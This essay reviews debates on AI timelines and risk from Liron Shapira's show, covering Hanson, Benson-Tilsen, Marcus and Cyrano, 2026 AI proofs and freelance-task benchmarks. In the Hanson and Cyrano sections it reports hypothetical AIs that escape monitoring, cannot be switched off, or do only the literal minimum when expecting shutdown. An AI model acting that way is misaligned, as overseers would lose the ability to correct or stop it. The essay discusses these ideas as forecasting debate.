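In the same livestream he also conceded that he was surprised AI could do so much that takes intelligence "without skipping even farther ahead". He had expected a jump within hours, and he admitted that the world was past the point by which he would have predicted a very rapid foom. But he said a rapid foom was never the "main load-bearing prediction", which is that vastly superhuman AI will arrive eventually. He added that progress does look like a foom when viewed over years instead of hours. This stretches the word too far, because if it covers several years of fast progress as well as a jump within hours, it no longer distinguishes his forecast from those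 of people who expect rapid but steady improvement.

Shapira had also asked the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson whether AI would soon find good enough answers to all the NP problems people care about, meaning problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Aaronson doubted it, partly because NP problems include breaking codes that people designed to be secure. He could imagine AI proving the Riemann hypothesis and settling whether P equals NP, that is, whether every NP problem is also easy to solve. He found it much harder to imagine an AI that could solve every natural open problem. Shapira conceded the point about codes but still thought AI might "shake out the entire bag of proofs".

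The results from autumn 2026 gave considerable support to Shapira's view. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI had released on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Aaronson also reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof introduced a completely new construction.

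Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with n, but the new method's time grows more slowly. The proof-checking program Lean verified OpenAI's proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

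A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November, six months after Aaronson said he could imagine one. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that can be mapped onto the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously, with a continuous inverse, but not smoothly in both directions, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). Whether P equals NP remained open.

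After these results, it is no longer plausible that models can only handle problems close to their training text, which is roughly how Shapira described GPT-4 in 2023. The results are weaker evidence against Byrnes, who had granted that a language model might come up with a new mathematical concept but doubted whether it could spend months building on one. The 3-SAT result makes it easier to believe that a model could invent the next learning algorithm. But a new way of training AI has to be tested in expensive experiments, whereas a computer can easily check a proof.

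### Paid work from start to finish

Most of what a company does isn't mathematics. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to Shapira's threshold because it tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), using 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do in fields such as architecture, game development and video. The median project had taken a person about 11 hours. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

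The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is some of the best evidence available for breadth and depth together, because the projects cover many trades and the standard is a professional's finished work.

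Founding a company requires more than completing the projects in the index. In the index, a client has already decided what is worth making and written it down. The agent doesn't have to find customers, negotiate with them, or deal for months with the consequences of its earlier decisions. Mistakes also add up. If a business needed ten pieces of work in a row and an agent got each right 41.3% of the time, all ten would succeed about once in 7,000 attempts. At 95% each, they would succeed 60% of the time. Real businesses can check their work and try again, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty. But they show how an agent could improve steadily at single projects and then become able to run a business rather suddenly, as Shapira expects.

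The software half of his threshold looks closer to being met. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is far more code than the product of "many thousands of lines" that Shapira had asked for in March. But Claude had an existing program to copy and a person supervising it, and Shapira's test requires an AI to build the product without either.

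## Guests who expect a longer wait or a slower effect

Robin Hanson judges AI by how many jobs machines have taken over. When he debated Shapira in July 2024, he extrapolated that trend and said AGI could be a century away. He put the chance of doom below 1%. Shapira wrote up the debate in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024), adding replies he thought of afterwards.

### Culture or brains

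As Hanson reads history, the time the economy takes to double has dropped abruptly more than once. In his main scenario, it drops again, from about 15 years to about two months, which would mean 64-fold growth in a year. But he doubts that one AI could advance rapidly while everyone else does not, because it is hard for a small part of the world to grow faster than the whole.

Hanson bases this on the history of human progress. People had large brains for about half a million years before growth took off, so he credits culture, which collects and spreads innovations. By Shapira's account, Hanson thinks apes could have had exponential growth too if they had been better at copying one another. Shapira calls culture "multiple brains passing notes" and asks whether an ape that could copy physicists perfectly would ever come up with relativity. He also imagines someone in 1970 arguing that people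 play chess well because they write books of openings and study each other's games. AlphaZero later beat them after starting with only the rules.

The half-million-year delay is hard to explain if brains alone drove human progress, and Shapira grants that human-level brains first had to build supports such as culture. Einstein, his example, also needed geometry that other mathematicians had worked out decades earlier. But Hanson's theory is stronger as an explanation of slow human progress than as a prediction of slow AI progress, because training gives a language model much of the written culture that people took thousands of years to collect.

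Shapira answers the point about small parts of the world by arguing that the boundary of the economy can move. Horses stopped sharing in economic growth once people no longer needed them for transport, and apes never shared in it. Humans will keep sharing in the growth of an AI economy only if their work stays useful to it or the AIs care about them.

### Would the job figures give enough warning?

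Hanson thinks that people can do little about the dangers of a system they know only in the abstract, and that job data will show when to start worrying. Shapira replies that a tiger species watching the Industrial Revolution would have had decades to respond, but would have needed hundreds of thousands of years to evolve a response. To survive, the tigers would have had to act when humans were still telling stories around campfires.

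The comparison exaggerates the problem, because people can respond by changing laws, which is far faster than changing genes. Their warning time would depend on the speed of the change. Suppose AI does 1% of all jobs. If that share doubles every year, it passes half in just under six years, which is long enough for governments to act. If it doubles every two months, as fast as the future economy Hanson describes, it passes half in about 11 months. So Hanson's plan to wait for the data is least safe in the future he considers most likely.

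Hanson also supports his low P(doom) by breaking the doom scenario into seven assumptions, including that an AI improves by orders of magnitude in a short time, that its goals conflict with human values, and that nobody manages to monitor it and shut it down. If each assumption has a 50% chance of being true and they are independent, the probability that all seven are true is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%.

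Shapira objects that the assumptions are linked. An AI that has become vastly more capable and has hostile goals would probably also have escaped its monitors. If three of the assumptions have a 50% chance each, and the other four have a 90% chance each once those three hold, the combined chance is 0.5^3 × 0.9^4, or about 8%, ten times Hanson's figure. Shapira also says that doom doesn't require a sudden jump, since an AI that took years or even decades to pull ahead would still be fast enough. Dropping one of the 50% assumptions doubles the combined chance to 16%.

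That is still well short of 50%, which would take an average of about 91% for each of the seven steps. The links between the steps account for part of the disagreement, but Shapira must also think that the first few steps are each much more than 50% likely. He and Hanson disagree most about the first step, whether a single mind can become vastly better than humanity at reaching goals. When a reader of Shapira's write-up asked what might lower his P(doom), he answered that the most likely thing was learning that the gap between current AI and human intelligence would take 50 years or more to close, because research on making AI safe would then have a better chance.

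### Benson-Tilsen and the missing ideas

Some guests expect a longer wait but are just as worried. Justin Helps, who makes the science channel Primer, gives only a 5% chance of doom by 2040 but 70% by 2100, according to Shapira's *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover* (April 2026). Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to use genetic engineering to produce smarter people who could make AI safe. In *Is AGI Really Decades Away?* (2025), Shapira supports the plan but doubts it will get far before AGI arrives.

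Benson-Tilsen argues that building a mind takes a set of deep ideas about intelligence, and that people probably don't have enough of them yet. In *Views on when AGI comes* (2023), he disputes the argument that AGI must be close because companies are increasing computing power so quickly. That argument works only if they are also increasing everything else AGI needs, and he thinks the supply of great original thinkers has barely grown. He is also unpersuaded by the claim that no obstacle to AGI remains, because people can fail to see any obstacle and still not know how to build AGI, just as they can with a bridge.

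He dislikes giving dates, partly because other people copy them and partly because a single number doesn't show the reasoning. But he suggests modeling the wait with an Erlang distribution, which describes the time until a given number of random events have happened. Suppose the missing ideas come one at a time, once a decade on average. The chance of having them all within ten years is 63% if one is missing, 26% if two are, and 8% if three are. If those three cases are equally likely, the overall chance is about 33%.

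In the same model, if AI helped researchers find a new idea every two years instead of every ten, the chance of finding three within a decade would rise from 8% to 88%. Benson-Tilsen says adding people barely speeds up work in which each idea depends on the last, but an AI that thinks faster than people might speed it up. Shapira thinks the gap may close much sooner. Discussing Steven Byrnes's similar argument in March 2026, he said he could imagine a research paper two weeks later making the gaps "way smaller".

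In 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated AI timelines with the AI researcher Abram Demski in a written exchange, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski gave about a 50% chance of a self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between copying an idea and arriving at it oneself. Children work out what a chair is largely on their own and then attach the word to it, whereas he thinks language models mostly copy. He sees the models' need for enormous amounts of text as another sign that they lack something.

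Demski had expected AI to keep going past the human level, because stopping there would be an odd coincidence. Benson-Tilsen replied that the training data comes from humans, so progress could well stall within the human range. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as first stated, but pointed out that companies had since found ways around the limit, such as training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. He also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models on roughly as much language as a person learns from and reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That shows models can learn from far less data, though GPT-2 could do very little by 2026 standards.

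Demski also admitted that his forecast depended on whom he had talked to last. He expected superintelligence in decades after talking with Benson-Tilsen, and in less than ten years after talking with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027.

Benson-Tilsen and Shapira debated on the show in November 2025 and argued over which of them was overconfident. In writing, Benson-Tilsen has claimed only that AGI isn't extremely likely within ten years. Shapira had said a few months before the debate that AGI would most likely take 1 to 15 years, maybe 20 or 30. These positions overlap, and neither man can rule out the other's dates.

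They also looked for tests, and one proposal was to have an AI prove Cantor's theorem from scratch. The theorem states that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. The proof starts by supposing that the members can be paired with subsets so that no subset is left out. The members that are not in their own paired subset form another subset, so some member, d, must be paired with it. But then d is in that subset exactly when it isn't, which is impossible, so no such pairing exists. The proof takes only a few lines, but someone had to think of forming that subset. Because the proof appears in ordinary training text, researchers would have to remove the theorem and everything that builds on it, including much of modern mathematics.

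Shapira offered a "black box" test for AGI. The term usually means judging a system by its output without looking inside, which fits his practice of measuring intelligence by outcomes. Benson-Tilsen cares about how a system gets its ideas, so an impressive result might change Shapira's view much more than Benson-Tilsen's.

New mathematics avoids the problem with Cantor's theorem, because nobody has already written the answer down. Demski reported in 2025 that when he asked models to prove new theorems, they tended to assume what they were supposed to prove. In 2026, models proved theorems that had defeated specialists for decades. This is hard for Benson-Tilsen to dismiss, because by his own definitions anyone who produces a novel idea must have arrived at it rather than copied it. He could still say that a few new ideas about precisely stated problems are a long way from the ideas needed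 to build a mind. But the results rule out the blunter claim of a 2026 guest known as Asian Dad Energy, who told Shapira in *AI Took His Job* that AI is "more like parroting of intelligence" and can't produce novel innovations.

### Marcus and the limits of scale

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has long argued that neural networks need explicit rules and symbols before they can reason reliably. In *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira (2025) describes their May 2025 debate on the show as being over whether P(doom) is about 50% or below 1%. They also discussed Marcus's older idea that the human brain is a "kluge", a clumsy patchwork produced by evolution. That idea helps Shapira's case, because a clumsy design leaves plenty of room for a better one.

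In a later conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, Marcus argues that AI companies are quietly abandoning the hypothesis that they can "just scale it", meaning that larger models and more data will be enough.

He has a good case on that narrower point. Companies now add training on checkable problems and connect models to other software. Some of the proofs of 2026 combined a neural network with a proof checker that follows strict logical rules, which is close to the mixture Marcus recommended. But this doesn't support a longer wait. If scale alone was never going to work and companies have found what to add, AGI could be nearer than it looked when they were relying on scale. Shapira's forecast doesn't depend on pure scaling either, since he expects a new kind of training.

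### Cyrano's superintelligence that changes little

Lee Cyrano, who called in to the March 2026 livestream, agreed with Shapira that superintelligence was coming soon, but said "I don't think it's going to matter for decades". He pointed out that electricity took decades to spread because it needed so much capital, and cited the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. People had expected computers to eliminate office jobs, but computers made bureaucracy cheaper and companies bought more of it.

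Both precedents are sound, but in both cases the technology eventually mattered. American productivity growth was about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then rose to nearly 3% for about a decade as companies reorganised around computers. Someone who judged computers by the statistics of 1987, when Solow made his remark, would not have foreseen that rise.

Shapira answered with the example of an AI chief executive. People have built multibillion-dollar companies entirely online, so he thought an AI that could do the same was "maybe a couple of years away", and that whoever started it could keep the money. He found it hard to see how that could go unnoticed. The owner would certainly notice, but the effect might not show up in national statistics. A thousand companies each adding a billion dollars a year would add a trillion dollars, about 3% of the American economy.

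Cyrano accepted that AI could do much of an entrepreneur's thinking, but he didn't think instructions would be enough. He argued that companies give chief executives shares because no contract can cover every situation. An AI that expected its owner to switch it off when the job was done would do only what its instructions literally required, so he proposed giving AIs property rights. Shapira replied that human founders need shares because they want other things, such as a family or a legacy, while an AI could just want the company to succeed. Cyrano countered that an agent that keeps learning for months will also change what it wants. This is a serious objection to Shapira's idea of a profitable AI chief executive, but it is also close to Shapira's own reason for expecting AI to go out of control.

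Cyrano thought AI firms would have no reason to overthrow a government that enforced their contracts, because they would then have to enforce the contracts themselves. That is plausible while they still need human courts and trading partners. But he also expected some AIs to become self-sustaining and survive regardless of what their makers wanted. Shapira said this sounded "pretty close to the end game where no human has an off button". An economy full of firms that nobody can switch off would be a large change, even if productivity grew slowly.

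They also disagreed, as Shapira and Hanson had, about whether a superintelligence would act as one mind. Cyrano cited the CAP theorem, which says that when a network failure cuts some copies of a database off from others, the database can't both answer every request and keep all its copies consistent. He thought an AI spread around the world would likewise break up into separate agents that had to bargain. Shapira said Google's Spanner database had made the theorem irrelevant. The theorem still applies to Spanner, which refuses some requests during a split, but splits are so rare that users seldom notice, so Shapira was right that it needn't matter much in practice.

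In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks when an AI could advance technology by a century in one year "if given independent control of resources like labs and factories". This definition helps separate Cyrano's claims from Shapira's. Cyrano can agree that such an AI is coming soon and still doubt that anyone will give it those resources, while Shapira thinks it could get them for itself.

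### What economic figures can settle

So far, AI's effect on work is hard to see in national figures. Studies disagree about whether it is reducing employment among young people, and American productivity is growing more slowly than it did in the computer boom. Hanson and Cyrano would both expect this. But weak figures are also compatible with very capable AI, because a large gain in one occupation can nearly disappear in a national average. Shapira's impression of his own work would suggest that programming becomes seven times cheaper. If programming made up 2% of all costs in the economy, total costs would then fall by 0.02 × 6/7, or about 1.7%, and only once. Shapira's failed unemployment forecast also supports his reply to Hanson, since AI improved quickly while the job figures he was watching did not move as he expected.

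Unlike job data, which can make AI look less advanced than it is, tests of AI ability can make it look more disruptive than it is. A high score can come years before a job disappears. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that even benchmarks made of realistic work tasks are a poor way to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

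Shapira's prediction of an AI chief executive would be a better test of the three forecasts than another year of ordinary statistics. His "couple of years" ends in about March 2028. If AIs can start and run large companies by then but machines have replaced few jobs, Hanson's measure will have failed to predict what AI can do. If AIs still can't, and job replacement has continued at its old pace, Hanson's approach will look better than Shapira's.

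If the AI chief executives do arrive, productivity growth above 5% a year for several years would be well beyond what the computer boom produced and would count heavily against Cyrano. If growth was still between 2% and 3% a decade after such AIs became widely available, and people still controlled them, Cyrano would have been right and Shapira wrong about the part that matters most to Shapira.
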